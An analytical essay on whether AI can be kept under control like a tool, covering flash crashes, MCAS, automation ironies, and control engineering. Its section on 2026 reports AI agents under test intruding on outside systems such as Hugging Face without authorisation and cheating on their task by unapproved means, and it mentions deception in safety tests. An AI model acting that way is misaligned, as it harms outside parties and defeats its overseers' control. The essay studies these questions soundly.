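A carpenter has all four abilities with a hammer. She directs each blow, knows roughly where the head will land, can stop whenever she likes, and can pull out a bent nail with the claw. This takes no extra effort because she supervises the hammer by using it.

A calculator comes close to being fully under its user's control. The user directs it by pressing keys and knows what kind of answer will appear, though not which number. Nobody could stop it in the middle of a sum, but this doesn't matter because it can only display a number. Mistakes are harder to correct, because someone who types 87 instead of 78 gets an exact answer to the wrong sum and will notice only if they have a rough idea of what the answer should be.

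Suppose a manager tells an AI agent to delete her company's out-of-date customer records. She chooses the goal, but the agent works out which records count as out of date. She may not foresee that it will include every customer who hasn't ordered for a year, even those with open complaints. By the time she looks, it may have deleted thousands of records, and she can restore them only if somebody kept a copy. The agent could just as well do the job perfectly. But to get the control that a carpenter has over a hammer without extra effort, the company must write careful instructions, test the agent on a copy of the records, keep a backup and pay someone to watch it.

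This weakens the step from premise 2 to premise 4. Hammers and calculators have a good record partly because their users could not skimp on control, or could skimp without much harm. That record is poor evidence about machines that cost money to control, because we can't learn from it whether people will spend the money.

Premise 2 also depends on what counts as losing control. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) grades such losses by severity (how many people they affect and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm). Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, separates cases where regaining control is extremely costly from cases where it is impossible. Premise 2 is false if every slip counts, since hammer heads fly off their handles. If only permanent and worldwide losses count, it is true but not very reassuring, because it would still be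 true if a machine killed hundreds of people.

### Control without intervening

People can also control a machine that they have no time to stop. A car's airbag inflates in a fraction of a second, too quickly for the driver to stop it, yet few people would call it out of control. Its engineers decided in advance which crashes should set it off, and it nearly always does what the driver would have wanted.

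Campaigners and governments had called for "meaningful human control" over weapons that select their own targets, but policy-makers and engineers had no detailed account of what the phrase meant. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) try to work out what such control requires. They reject the idea that keeping a person "in the loop" is enough. Someone whose only job is to press a button when a light comes on is in the loop, but may have too little information and too few options to influence what happens.

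Their first condition, *tracking*, requires the machine's behaviour to change if the relevant facts or human reasons change. They adapt it from a theory of moral responsibility by John Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who ask whether a person's way of making decisions responds to reasons. Someone with agoraphobia may see a very good reason to go out and help a stranger in the street but still be unable to go. Wiener's bottle factory has a similar defect, because it keeps making bottles after its owner no longer has a reason to want them.

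A machine can give excellent results without tracking the right thing. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a program that learned to distinguish wolves from huskies in photographs without error. Most of the wolves in its training pictures had snow behind them, and the program was sorting the pictures by snow, so it would have classified a husky in the snow as a wolf.

The wolf program poses a problem for the tool argument, which relies on past success. Tracking concerns what a machine would do in situations that have not yet come up, and past success is evidence about those situations only if people know what produced it. People know why a hammer behaves as it does, but they saw the wolf program's results and were wrong about what caused them.

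The other condition, *tracing*, is that people can follow an outcome back to at least one human who was in a position to understand the system and answer for it. A drunk driver may be incapable of driving safely at the moment of a crash, but is responsible because of the earlier decision to drink. Similarly, a pilot may have to leave a split-second manoeuvre to a collision-avoidance system, but should have made sure beforehand, personally or through others, that the system would let him do his duty. If a design fault prevented this, the responsibility moves back to the designers.

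Finding someone to blame is easier than meeting this condition. International Business Times Australia's *AI Safety for Business* describes a Canadian case from February 2024, in which Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after booking. The tribunal rejected the airline's argument that it was not liable for the chatbot's information, but the ruling did not establish that anyone at the airline could have foreseen or stopped the mistake. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven warn that blaming people who lacked the knowledge or the opportunity to act may be unfair and hard to enforce. They also accept that a machine can meet both conditions while serving bad goals.

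### How speed uses up the time to react

Where people can't rely on a machine to track their reasons, they need time to step in. Suppose a machine that performs 50 actions a second starts doing the wrong thing, and its supervisor needs 10 seconds to notice, understand and stop it. In that time it performs 500 more actions. If 1 in 100 is irreversible, such as a payment that nobody can recall, the expected number of irreversible actions is

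50 actions per second × 10 seconds × 0.01 = 5.

Each of the three numbers offers a way to reduce the damage:

| Arrangement | Actions before the machine stops | Expected irreversible actions |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor reacts in 10 seconds | 500 | 5 |
| Supervisor reacts in 5 seconds | 250 | 2.5 |
| Automatic stop after 20 actions | 20 | 0.2 |
| Supervisor reacts in 10 seconds, but only 1 action in 10,000 is irreversible | 500 | 0.05 |

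Training the supervisor to react twice as fast only halves the damage. To match the automatic stop, she would have to react in 0.4 seconds. Even then, if each action independently has a 1 in 100 chance of being irreversible, there is about an 18% chance that at least one of the 20 is, compared with more than 99% for 500 actions. Making actions reversible works best in this example, and it doesn't depend on anyone reacting quickly.

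It is hard to decide what should trigger the automatic stop. A device can halt the machine after 20 *wrong* actions only if it can detect a wrong action. If nobody knows how to build one that can, a cruder device could halt the machine after every 20 actions until the supervisor has checked them. The machine would then work for 0.4 seconds and wait 10 seconds for each check, which would slow it from 50 actions a second to fewer than two. An owner who bought the machine for its speed would be strongly tempted to let it do more between checks, or to approve the actions without reading them.

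The calculation also assumes that the supervisor is watching. If she is away for an hour, the machine performs 180,000 actions, about 1,800 of them irreversible.

### Two machines that outran their operators

Machines were acting too fast for people to keep up well before there were AI agents. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged and then recovered most of the loss within about half an hour. *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), a report by the staffs of two federal regulators, the CFTC and the SEC, traced the fall to an investor who used a computer program to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, which are bets on the future level of the S&P 500 share index. The investor wanted to protect itself against a fall in the value of shares it already owned.

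The program offered contracts at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price or the time, according to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*. Since volume tends to rise in a panic, a rule like this can sell faster just when buyers are hardest to find. The $4.1 billion sale took 20 minutes, though one of that size would usually take five hours, according to a newspaper account cited in Posner's *SEC/CFTC Report on Market Crash*. At its lowest point, the Dow Jones index of leading shares was 9.1% below where it had started the day.

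*Causes of the May 6th “flash crash”*, by a blogger with experience in the investment business, points out that the fund's manager could have set a minimum price for the sale, or told the program to check back after selling part of the order. The seller had apparently made only one earlier sale this large. People handled part of that one, and it took five hours.

Another machine then stopped the fall. According to a passage of the official findings reprinted by Mother Jones (2010), the program had sold about 35,000 contracts by 2:45 p.m., and at 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused trading in the E-Mini for five seconds. Selling pressure eased, buyers came back, and prices stabilised when trading resumed. CME Group (2010), which owns the exchange, credits the pause with giving traders a chance to enter, change or cancel orders. The company has an interest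 in praising its own safeguard, but the SEC (2010) also dated the rebound from the pause in slides it presented that May.

The safeguard worked partly by luck. Benzinga's *SEC Report* quotes regulators admitting that none of the market-wide circuit breakers went off that day. The selling program also kept selling into a rising market until 2:51, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reports that an advisory committee later concluded that five seconds had been enough this time but might be too short after a big news event. The causes are also less certain than this account suggests, because the US government later alleged that a trader's fake orders had contributed, which some economists think is highly unlikely.

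Whatever else contributed, the program did what its user had told it to do. It failed at tracking because it took no account of the price, which the seller presumably cared about.

A machine doesn't have to be very fast for people to lose control of it. The Boeing 737 MAX airliner had software called MCAS, which pushed the plane's nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, so a single faulty sensor could set it off in normal flight, and it could push the nose down again after the pilots had raised it. This happened on Lion Air Flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total.

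Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee found in its 2019 final report on the Lion Air crash that Boeing had made wrong assumptions about how pilots would respond, and that the pilots' manuals and training did not cover MCAS. In September 2020, the US House transportation committee reported that a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond to the fault in a simulator and called the result catastrophic. Federal guidelines assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds.

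The pilots could turn MCAS off with two cockpit switches that cut power to the motor it used. On the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight, a crew with the same fault used them and landed safely. The Ethiopian crew used them too, but by then they were flying too fast to move the tail surface back by hand from where MCAS had put it.

MCAS responded to a false sensor reading as its designers had specified. Safety engineers have a method for analyzing accidents like this, and *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) applies it to AI. The engineers model the whole system as a control structure and look for dangerous interactions between its parts as well as for parts that break. For the 737 MAX, the structure would include the sensor, the software, the pilots, their manuals and the officials who approved the design.

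Regulators around the world grounded the 737 MAX within days of the second crash. US airlines resumed passenger flights in December 2020, after Boeing had changed MCAS to compare two sensors and to stop repeatedly pushing the nose down. The authorities therefore kept control of the model even though pilots had lost control of two aircraft. Premise 2 is much more plausible for kinds of machine than for individual machines, because people can usually redesign a machine after it has failed. Premise 4 therefore depends on the first failures of new machines being small enough for people to survive and learn from.

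### The supervisor's job

The selling program and MCAS both left people to deal with whatever the designers had not expected. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper mainly about industrial plants, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why this tends to go badly. She argued that designers automate a process because they think human operators are unreliable, then leave those operators the tasks the designers could not work out how to automate.

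As the machine gets better, operators get less practice at these tasks and lose their skill, yet they have to take over when something has gone wrong and the work is harder than usual. Bainbridge also cited research which found that people cannot keep up effective attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. An automatic system can make this worse by compensating for a fault, which hides it until it is too large to control. She therefore wanted automatic systems to fail in obvious ways.

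She also saw that when a computer decides faster or weighs more information than a person can, no supervisor can verify each decision as it happens. The supervisor can only judge whether the results look acceptable. But the company probably installed the computer because it makes these decisions better than people do, so the supervisor's judgment may be worse than the computer's.

Her argument affects the calculation about speed because the supervisor's reaction time is not fixed at 10 seconds. Suppose the machine goes wrong ten times a year and causes 5 irreversible actions each time, or 50 in all. Engineers then improve it until it goes wrong only once a year. The supervisor has less reason to watch and now takes 200 seconds to react, so the single failure causes 100 irreversible actions. These numbers are invented, and in practice better reliability usually helps, but they show how a machine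 can go wrong less often and still do more damage. Bainbridge thought that the most successful automatic systems might need the greatest investment in operator training, whereas a company that automates generally hopes to invest less in it.

### Control as engineering

Premise 4 would be hard to defend if control depended on alert supervisors, but the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that it doesn't have to. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they describe AI as a tool that people can and should keep under control, without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. They agree that having a person approve every action is usually a bad method. It loses most of the benefit of automation, so either the approver starts approving actions without checking them or the company loses to a less careful competitor. They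 are also sceptical of relying on *alignment*, which means training the AI system itself to behave as people intend.

They recommend methods between these extremes, many of them from older kinds of engineering. Auditors can examine a system before release and at intervals afterwards. Monitoring can alert a person when the system behaves unexpectedly. Under the rule of *least privilege*, a program gets access only to what its task requires, so the agent that sorts customer records might be able to mark a record for deletion but not delete it. A *fail-safe* puts a system into a safe state when it malfunctions, and a *circuit breaker* stops it when it crosses a set limit. Designers can also make a system's actions reversible. For the few jobs that need superhuman speed, such as controlling a nuclear reactor, they favour narrow automatic devices for the fast steps, with people in control of the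 whole system.

In the speed example, least privilege and reversible actions reduce the share of actions that do lasting harm, and circuit breakers reduce the number of actions before the machine stops. None of them needs a faster supervisor. The share-price crash supports this approach quite well, since the five-second pause did what no trader could have done in time. Narayanan and Kapoor cite the crash as a case where failure led to new curbs on automated trading.

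Narayanan and Kapoor also expect people to use these methods. They think poorly controlled AI would make too many mistakes to be good business, and that a growing share of human work will consist of controlling AI. They compare four developers of self-driving cars. Waymo, which had a reputation for caution, came to lead the field. Cruise was more aggressive, lost its licence and was due to close, while Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. Tesla faced lawsuits, and they did not reach a conclusion about it. This is a small sample from an industry where crashes are visible and easy to trace to a company. They concede that social media companies had weaker incentives, because it is much harder to establish who is responsible for harm from a recommendation program. They leave military AI out of their analysis.

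To explain why they do not expect a catastrophe, they imagine a robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. If it ignored traffic laws or tried to steal the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone trusted it with important decisions. In general, they think, a machine has to prove itself in minor tasks before it gets major ones. The wolf program suggests a weakness in this argument, because it would have passed any test that used the same kind of photographs. They do discuss systems that behave well only during testing, but they treat deception as an engineering problem that developers can work on.

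*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to their essay, objects that spreading slowly through the economy does not make AI similar to earlier technologies. Electricity gave people better ways to act on the world, whereas AI can itself act on the world after a short request. This is a fair criticism of any argument that AI will be easy to control because its adoption will be slow. But it doesn't refute the case for engineering, since circuit breakers and limited permissions are meant for machines that act on their own. The essay's optimism depends more on the claim that AI will not be meaningfully more capable than people assisted by AI. If that is wrong, a machine might find ways around safeguards that its designers thought adequate.

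### The record of 2026

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic reported that AI agents under test had acted on outside computer systems without authorisation (Harvard Magazine, *Treat AI Like a New Species, Harvard Scientist Says*). In the most prominent case, in July, OpenAI's agents intruded on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The incident is directly relevant to premise 4, and people drew opposite conclusions from it.

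One reading of the episode is that it was ordinary negligence. Klonick (2026), in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out*, points out that OpenAI had lowered the models' safeguards for the test, and that several security specialists called the episode a failure of containment. She thinks the company's account of astonishingly capable models also served as advertising shortly before it hoped to go public. In her view, the evidence shows ordinary firms cutting corners, and lawmakers should respond by requiring incident reports and independent audits and by making firms liable for harm to outsiders. According to a University of Sydney article, the episode was likewise a gross failure of security governance, and talk of an agent "going rogue" shifts blame from the company to the technology.

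Others see the incident as a sign of how goal-directed systems tend to behave, since more access or less supervision may help a system achieve its goal, whatever the goal is. Center for Humane Technology's *Why Loss of Control Is Not Science Fiction* goes further and names power-seeking as the underlying cause of deceptive behaviour in safety tests. The July incident doesn't establish anything so general. According to Klonick, OpenAI's explanation was that the models were trying to cheat on the task it had given them. That is worrying evidence that they pursued a task by unapproved means, but it doesn't show that they sought power.

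The two readings are compatible. Klonick writes that the models got out because "someone left the door open". That may explain why nothing stopped the agents, but an open door would not make a hammer leave a shed. The agents needed stopping because they were pursuing a goal. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* takes a similar middle position. It finds little evidence that the agents acted of their own volition, but does not dismiss the danger, since software can do terrible damage without being autonomous or self-aware.

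Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) gives reason to doubt that more careful companies will prevent a repetition, even if carelessness was the main cause. It draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued in 1984 that very complex systems will have accidents even under flawless management. The article compares the incident with the Morris worm of 1988, a student's experimental program that spread to about 6,000 computers, roughly a tenth of the internet. The student had only meant to measure the network's size, and realised within hours that he could no longer contain the program. A loose group of administrators, many of them strangers to one another, worked through the night to stop it. The US then set up a permanent response team, but a wider network of such teams took well over a decade to build. People did recover from the accident,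 but premise 2 somewhat overstates how well that night went.

Narayanan and Kapoor revised their view in September 2026. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents*, they maintain that known methods of control would have prevented the July incident, and that OpenAI did not use them. But they deny that control is solved. They argue that as agents become more capable, controlling them will require enough investment in new methods, in practical tools, and in organisations that adopt them. They also admit that they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions, paid too little attention to risks during development and testing, and underestimated how quickly AI could improve in particular fields such as cybersecurity.

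These are important concessions. Their paperclip robot was supposed to fail in a harmless trial before anyone gave it serious responsibilities, but in July the trial itself harmed an outside company. They also predicted that bad control would be bad business, but that incentive did not make a leading developer careful in time. They still think that one part of their original view has held up. The agents' misbehaviour became public while the agents were far from causing serious harm and were bad at hiding what they had done, which gave people a warning. Premise 4 depends on this condition, which held in July. It is harder to say whether the agents that cause the next incident will be equally clumsy.

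According to Klonick, Hugging Face counted tens of thousands of automated actions that had taken place before anyone noticed the incident. Whatever the agents' exact pace, the delay in noticing mattered far more than anyone's reaction time.

After the incidents, developers could still pause training or withhold a model. Axios reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. In September Reuters, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, reported that the company had shelved the release of a model that did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests. Governments also had some power. Klonick writes that in June the Trump administration used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its most advanced models from public use. After the July incident, two members of Congress proposed a law that would require large AI companies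 to build a way to shut down their systems. Klonick doubts that a kill switch would address OpenAI's problem, which Klonick attributes to bad containment and no outside oversight.

Gyges (2026), in *AI Isn't That Dangerous*, argues that people can simply unplug today's AI, which needs humans to supply electricity, hardware and maintenance around the clock. Writing in late November, Gyges adds that there had been no big incident since July, because companies had begun to watch their systems. That may be partly true, but incidents become known only if somebody notices and reports them. Millar (2026), in *We Have Failed Our First Collective AI Safety Challenge*, lists intrusions by Google's models that the company announced on 18 September but that had happened the previous May. A few months without a known incident are therefore weak evidence that none occurred.

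Unplugging a machine also requires knowing which one to unplug. Joshua Joseph, chief AI scientist at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, told Harvard Magazine that people would have to trace the harm to a particular agent, find the hardware it runs on and whoever is responsible for it, and have a way to force a shutdown. He fears that the last two steps could be impossible if the agent runs abroad or is spread over many computers. The agents in the July attack belonged to OpenAI, a known company that was willing to stop them. Even so, Hugging Face did not know whose agents were behind the attack when it described it publicly on 16 July, and OpenAI did not announce that they were its own until 21 July.

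## What changes when one machine joins many capabilities

According to the replacement argument, a person using a tool still has to do the rest of the job, but a robot could do that too. How plausible this is depends on what the rest of the job involves, which people who compare AI with hammers rarely specify.

### What the user supplies

Suppose a joiner uses a saw, a drill and a spirit level to put up a bookshelf in an alcove. He sees that the alcove is wider at the back than at the front. He knows the shelf must hold heavy books. He measures before he cuts and marks the wall before he drills. When the drill hits something harder than plaster, he stops and works out whether it could be a pipe. Finally, he checks that the shelf is level and leans on it to test its strength. The tools do most of the cutting and drilling, while he supplies perception, a goal, an order of steps, a response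 to a surprise and a check on the result.

To replace the joiner, a machine would have to supply four of these. It would not have to supply the goal, because the joiner's customer chose that. Like Aristotle's shuttle, a machine that took instructions as well as the joiner does could take over his work without deciding what the work was for.

Jobs usually involve more tasks than outsiders notice. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor quote Karen Levy's account of truck drivers, who, besides driving, keep food at the right temperature, secure loads, inspect the truck twice a day, make repairs, and deal with customers and paperwork. A truck that could drive itself along a motorway would not do any of these other tasks.

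For work on a computer, premise 2 is already partly true. In *How are AI agents used?*, Stein (2026) collected 177,436 tools, meaning functions that AI agents can call, and sorted them into perception, reasoning and action. A perception tool might search for concert tickets, a reasoning tool might work through a biomedical question, and an action tool might send money or click a mouse. An agent with all three kinds can look, decide and act in turn, so a program can now coordinate the tools, as the joiner did. Whether robots can do the same with physical work is a separate question.

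A machine that joins many capabilities also combines their failures. Suppose it does a job in five steps and gets each one right 95% of the time. If the failures are independent and any one of them spoils the job, the machine gets 0.95⁵, or about 77%, of its jobs right. A person using five equally reliable tools can notice a bad cut before drilling into the board, and so gets more than 77% of jobs right. A machine that replaced that person would need to be good at checking its work, or so reliable at every step that checking hardly mattered. Narayanan and Kapoor see the gap between what AI can do and what it does reliably as a major barrier to useful AI agents.

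### A job of ten hours

Suppose a job takes a person 10 hours by hand. Tools speed up 8 of those hours tenfold, and the other 2 go on the seeing, deciding and checking that the tools can't do. The job now takes

8 ÷ 10 + 2 = 2.8 hours.

Better tools can't shorten the job much further. Even if they worked infinitely fast, the person's own steps would still take 2 hours. Those steps have grown from 20% of the working time to 71%. This fits the experience behind the tool argument, since good equipment increases the importance of the part that only a person can do.

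Now suppose a robot works as fast as the tools on the first 8 hours and also does the last 2, but only at half the person's speed. It needs 0.8 + 4 = 4.8 hours, which is a good deal slower than the person with tools. But it needs no person. If the worker costs $30 an hour, the labour for one job costs 2.8 × $30 = $84. If all other costs and the quality of the result are the same, the robot is cheaper when

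4.8 × its hourly cost < $84,

that is, when it costs less than $17.50 an hour.

So a machine can replace a worker while being worse at some of the steps, though people often take comfort in what they still do better than any machine. The worker in this example is twice as fast at everything the tools can't do, but an employer who can get the robot for $17 an hour still has a reason to use it.

The calculation assumes that nobody supervises the robot. If supervisors also cost $30 an hour, the price at which the robot becomes worthwhile falls quickly:

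| Supervision | Cost per job | Robot is cheaper below |
|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $17.50 an hour |
| A person checks the result for half an hour | $15 | $14.38 an hour |
| One person watches four robots | $36 | $10 an hour |
| One person watches two robots | $72 | $2.50 an hour |
| One person watches one robot | $144 | Never |

Replacing a worker with a robot that needs constant watching saves no money, since the watcher alone costs more than the worker did. Employers who buy robots to save wages therefore have a financial reason to watch them as little as possible, which helps explain the connection Kasirzadeh and Gabriel drew between saving labour and losing oversight.

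Premise 3 is also stronger than the argument requires. If the robot could do all but six minutes of each job, one person could do the rest for 28 jobs in the 2.8 hours that one job used to take. Unless orders grew enormously, the firm would need far fewer people.

### Where people are the bottleneck

The example assumes that people know which hours the tools speed up. Programming has unusually good measurements of this because programmers record each stage of their work. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) covers more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, and three generations of AI tools between 2022 and 2026. The first generation suggests code as the developer types. The second is an agent that writes and edits code alongside the developer, and the third is an agent that works on an assignment unattended.

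Demirer and colleagues matched each developer who adopted an AI coding tool with one who had been similarly active in the same week a year earlier. They didn't compare adopters with other developers from the same period, because many who appeared not to use AI might have been using it privately. As a further check, they applied the method to coding tools without AI.

Researchers found that the number of commits, or saved bundles of changes, rose by 40% with the first generation of coding tools, 140% with the first two and 180% with all three. But the gains were smaller at stages closer to a finished product. Developers with all three generations wrote about 17 times as many lines of code, but they submitted only 2.5 times as many changes for review, worked on 1.5 times as many projects and published 1.3 times as many releases, the packaged versions that users install.

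Demirer and colleagues explain this with what economists call a weak link. Someone still has to review code and decide when a product is ready, and these steps limit the gains from speeding up earlier work. The researchers estimated an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort. This number measures how easily one can replace the other. At zero, more of one is useless without more of the other, and 0.25 is fairly close to that. In their model, even unlimited automation of the early stages produces a limited gain, just as infinitely fast tools still left 2 hours of work in the 10-hour example. A firm in that example would get a 30% rise in output if perfect tools took over only about 2.3 of the hours.

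Users may be another bottleneck. The number of new applications rose in most of the four marketplaces the researchers examined, but total use of new applications in their first three months rose in none. The new applications may be poor, or people may need time to find them. The study can't distinguish these explanations, and it has only indirect evidence of quality. It also leaves out most software that companies write for their own use. The percentages may not apply to other fields, because generative AI has advanced furthest in software.

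These results support premise 1 of the replacement argument even for quite advanced AI, because people still had to review what the unattended agents wrote. They are less reassuring about premise 2. Employers have the most reason to automate slow human steps next, and MIT Sloan reports that the researchers concluded the gains depend on whether AI can ease the later steps too. People also catch mistakes during those steps, so a company that removed them to get more releases would lose some control over what the agents wrote.

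### Whether the danger lies in the combination

Some writers think that joining capabilities is also what makes AI dangerous. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), the physicist Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, uses AGI to mean *autonomous* general intelligence rather than the usual artificial general intelligence. He treats autonomy, generality and intelligence as separate properties, and thinks systems strong in one or two of them can be useful tools. He wants people not to build systems that combine a high degree of all three, as humans do, because such systems could replace people or escape their control.

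The claim is somewhat plausible. A program that predicts the shapes of proteins is highly capable but does nothing else, so people know roughly the worst it can do. A chat assistant can discuss almost anything, but a person takes part at every step. A system that is highly capable, works across many subjects and acts on its own has neither safeguard.

According to Stein, an agent's underlying language model determines how likely it is to misbehave, while its tools determine whether the misbehaviour does any harm. An agent with only reasoning tools might deceive its user or give bad advice, but it can't delete a database. Stein cites deployed agents that deleted live databases, and attributes the damage to their tools, which allowed irreversible actions.

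But a machine doesn't need all three properties to do harm. The program behind the 2010 share-price crash could only sell contracts and followed a very simple rule. Its narrowness helped the recovery because the exchange knew which market to pause. If the program had also been able to write emails, move money and hire contractors, no single safeguard could have blocked every way it might do harm. A better claim is that joining capabilities makes it harder to know where a failure will happen, and so where to prepare for it.

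If combining capabilities is the problem, one response is to keep them separate. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his co-authors distinguish understanding the world from acting on it to reach a goal. They propose a "Scientist AI" that would form theories from data and answer questions with probabilities, but would have no goals. They think it could speed up research and act as a check on AI agents.

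Eric Drexler questioned whether one machine needs to combine many capabilities. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, he observed that developers mostly build AI to provide particular services that complete limited tasks, such as translating a text or testing a design. He argued that people could keep adding services until they covered every task, including developing new services. Together, the services would be as capable as any AGI, but no single system would pursue its own goals across all those tasks.

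Drexler's proposal is a good answer to the claim that broad capability must come as a single agent. It doesn't show that people will build AI in the safer way, and Drexler accepted that they could also build agents. It also leaves open whether people or software will connect the services. If a person reads the output of one service and decides what to ask of the next, work will often wait for that person, as the code on GitHub waited for reviewers. If a planning service sends its plans straight to the services that carry them out, the collection may behave much like an agent even though each part is narrow.

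Drexler's argument is about control, and it gives people little reason to worry less about their jobs. An employer who buys ten services that together do an accountant's job needs the accountant no more than one who buys a single robot accountant. The replacement argument is framed around one machine, but it applies equally to many, provided that nobody is needed to pass work between them.

### AI kept as a tool

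The dispute about whether people could keep powerful AI as a tool is older than today's chatbots. In May 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued that the Singularity Institute, a research group that feared superhuman AI, had neglected the difference between a tool and an agent. An agent works out which action would best achieve a goal and carries it out, while a tool makes the same calculation but shows its user the result and the alternatives. His example of a tool was Google Maps, which calculates a good route and displays it but doesn't drive the car. Karnofsky thought even extremely capable AI could work like this, with a person deciding what to do.

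Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the institute, replied the next month. He thought the example worked because drivers know what makes a route good, and a map has only roads to choose from. A plan for curing a disease would have a vast number of consequences, and nobody could read a list of all of them. The program would have to select the ones its users would want to know about, so it would need a very good grasp of what people care about. Yudkowsky considered this a large part of what made a safe agent hard to build, so building a tool that only displays its results would involve much of the same difficulty.

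Yudkowsky's objection concerns checking, the last thing the person combining the tools supplied. Karnofsky's arrangement keeps a person in charge only if that person can tell a good plan from a bad one. A driver can judge a route fairly well, but a minister who receives a 4,000-page plan for the economy may be unable to judge it and have no better option than to sign it.

Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous essayist, made a different objection in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), arguing that agents would outcompete tools even if tools were safer. An agent doesn't have to wait for anyone to read and approve its proposals, so its owner gets results sooner and more cheaply. Gwern also expected agents to become more capable, because a system that can act can choose which data to collect, which experiments to try and how to spend its computing time. The table of supervision costs illustrates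 the economic argument, since a company that insists on one watcher for each robot can't compete with one that has a watcher for every four.

Stein found that action tools rose from 27% of agents' tool use in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026, the direction Gwern predicted. The rise came mainly from tools that let an agent operate a whole computer or browser. These figures come from downloads of publicly available tools, so they don't show how often agents used the tools afterward. About 90% of the downloads were for software work, and most of the action tools were for tasks of moderate importance, such as editing files. The data show that programmers have moved quickly from AI that reads to AI that acts. They provide much less evidence about hospitals or banks, although Stein did find fast growth in tools for financial transactions.

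The newest attempt to keep AI as a tool tries to deal with the problem inside the system. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, develop the Scientist AI proposal in mathematical detail. They distinguish predicting what agents will do from being an agent that makes predictions to influence events. They call a predictor *disinterested* if it has no stake in what its predictions cause.

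Their design has several safeguards. Before training, a program relabels most of the text so that a statement on a website becomes a record that someone made it. The predictor should then explain people's lies and ambitions rather than copy them. Training rewards the predictor only for fitting a fixed body of data, never for what happens after someone uses a prediction. If a user needs the system to act, separate code that people can inspect handles the action. That code first uses the predictor to estimate how much more likely a particular harm would be if the system answered than if it didn't, and withholds the answer if the increase is above a set limit.

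Bengio and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, training will probably not produce a dangerous predictor. To get a serious harm past the final check, a predictor would have to underestimate that harm in a coordinated way across many questions. This is unlikely to happen by accident, just as a student would be unlikely to get forty answers wrong by accident in a way that hid the same secret. The proof assumes that such patterns are very rare among the predictors that training could start from, and that nothing in the training favours them.

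The argument depends on these assumptions, and nobody has yet built the whole system. Bengio and colleagues state requirements for the relabelling step but give no finished method. Their result doesn't cover mistakes that come from too little data, or people who deliberately misuse the predictor.

The design partly answers Yudkowsky. A system that never gained anything from having its plans approved has no evident reason to make a bad plan look good. But somebody still has to specify which harms the final check should look for, and it is still hard to know which consequences matter. The design does not address Gwern's objection. Bengio and colleagues write that their guarantees "do not preclude the use of the Predictor as part of an agentic system". They also rule out training a system to prefer some future outcomes to others, the kind of training that Gwern expected to give agents their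 advantage. If Bengio and colleagues are right, people can build a very capable AI that is only a tool, but whether it stays one would depend on laws and on what competitors do.

### A person with AI against AI alone

Narayanan and Kapoor are optimistic about controlling AI partly because they think it will not be meaningfully more capable than people who use it. They reason that a person using a machine can do whatever the machine can do, and can add human judgment.

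They allow an exception for chess, where a person working with a program can hardly do better than follow its advice. They attribute this to speed, which they think is irrelevant to most real tasks. But a chess player who copies every move also matches the program, so the claim that a person using AI always keeps up with it can be true without being reassuring. Nobody would pay a person just to copy the moves, and a player who can't tell a brilliant move from a blunder isn't really supervising the program, so the claim is reassuring only where the person adds something.

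To make their view testable, Narayanan and Kapoor predicted in 2025 that AI would not "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the humans worked in teams and had simple automated tools. They predicted the same for persuading people to act against their own self-interest. They thought trained people were already close to the limit of what anyone could do at both tasks.

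*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on persuasion. In 18,978 text conversations, participants talked to either a person or an AI system, without being told which. In most of the experiments, they rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the topics and had about eight hours of paid preparation. They moved opinions by 8.3 points compared with a chat about something else, and AI moved them 4.6 points further. Afterwards, 43 of the debaters spent eight hours with a coaching tool that showed them what AI would have written at any point in their earlier conversations, but they did not become significantly more persuasive.

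In the last experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. AI raised the average donation about 21 pence above the control group's, and professional canvassers from a firm that had worked for the charity raised it about 7 pence.

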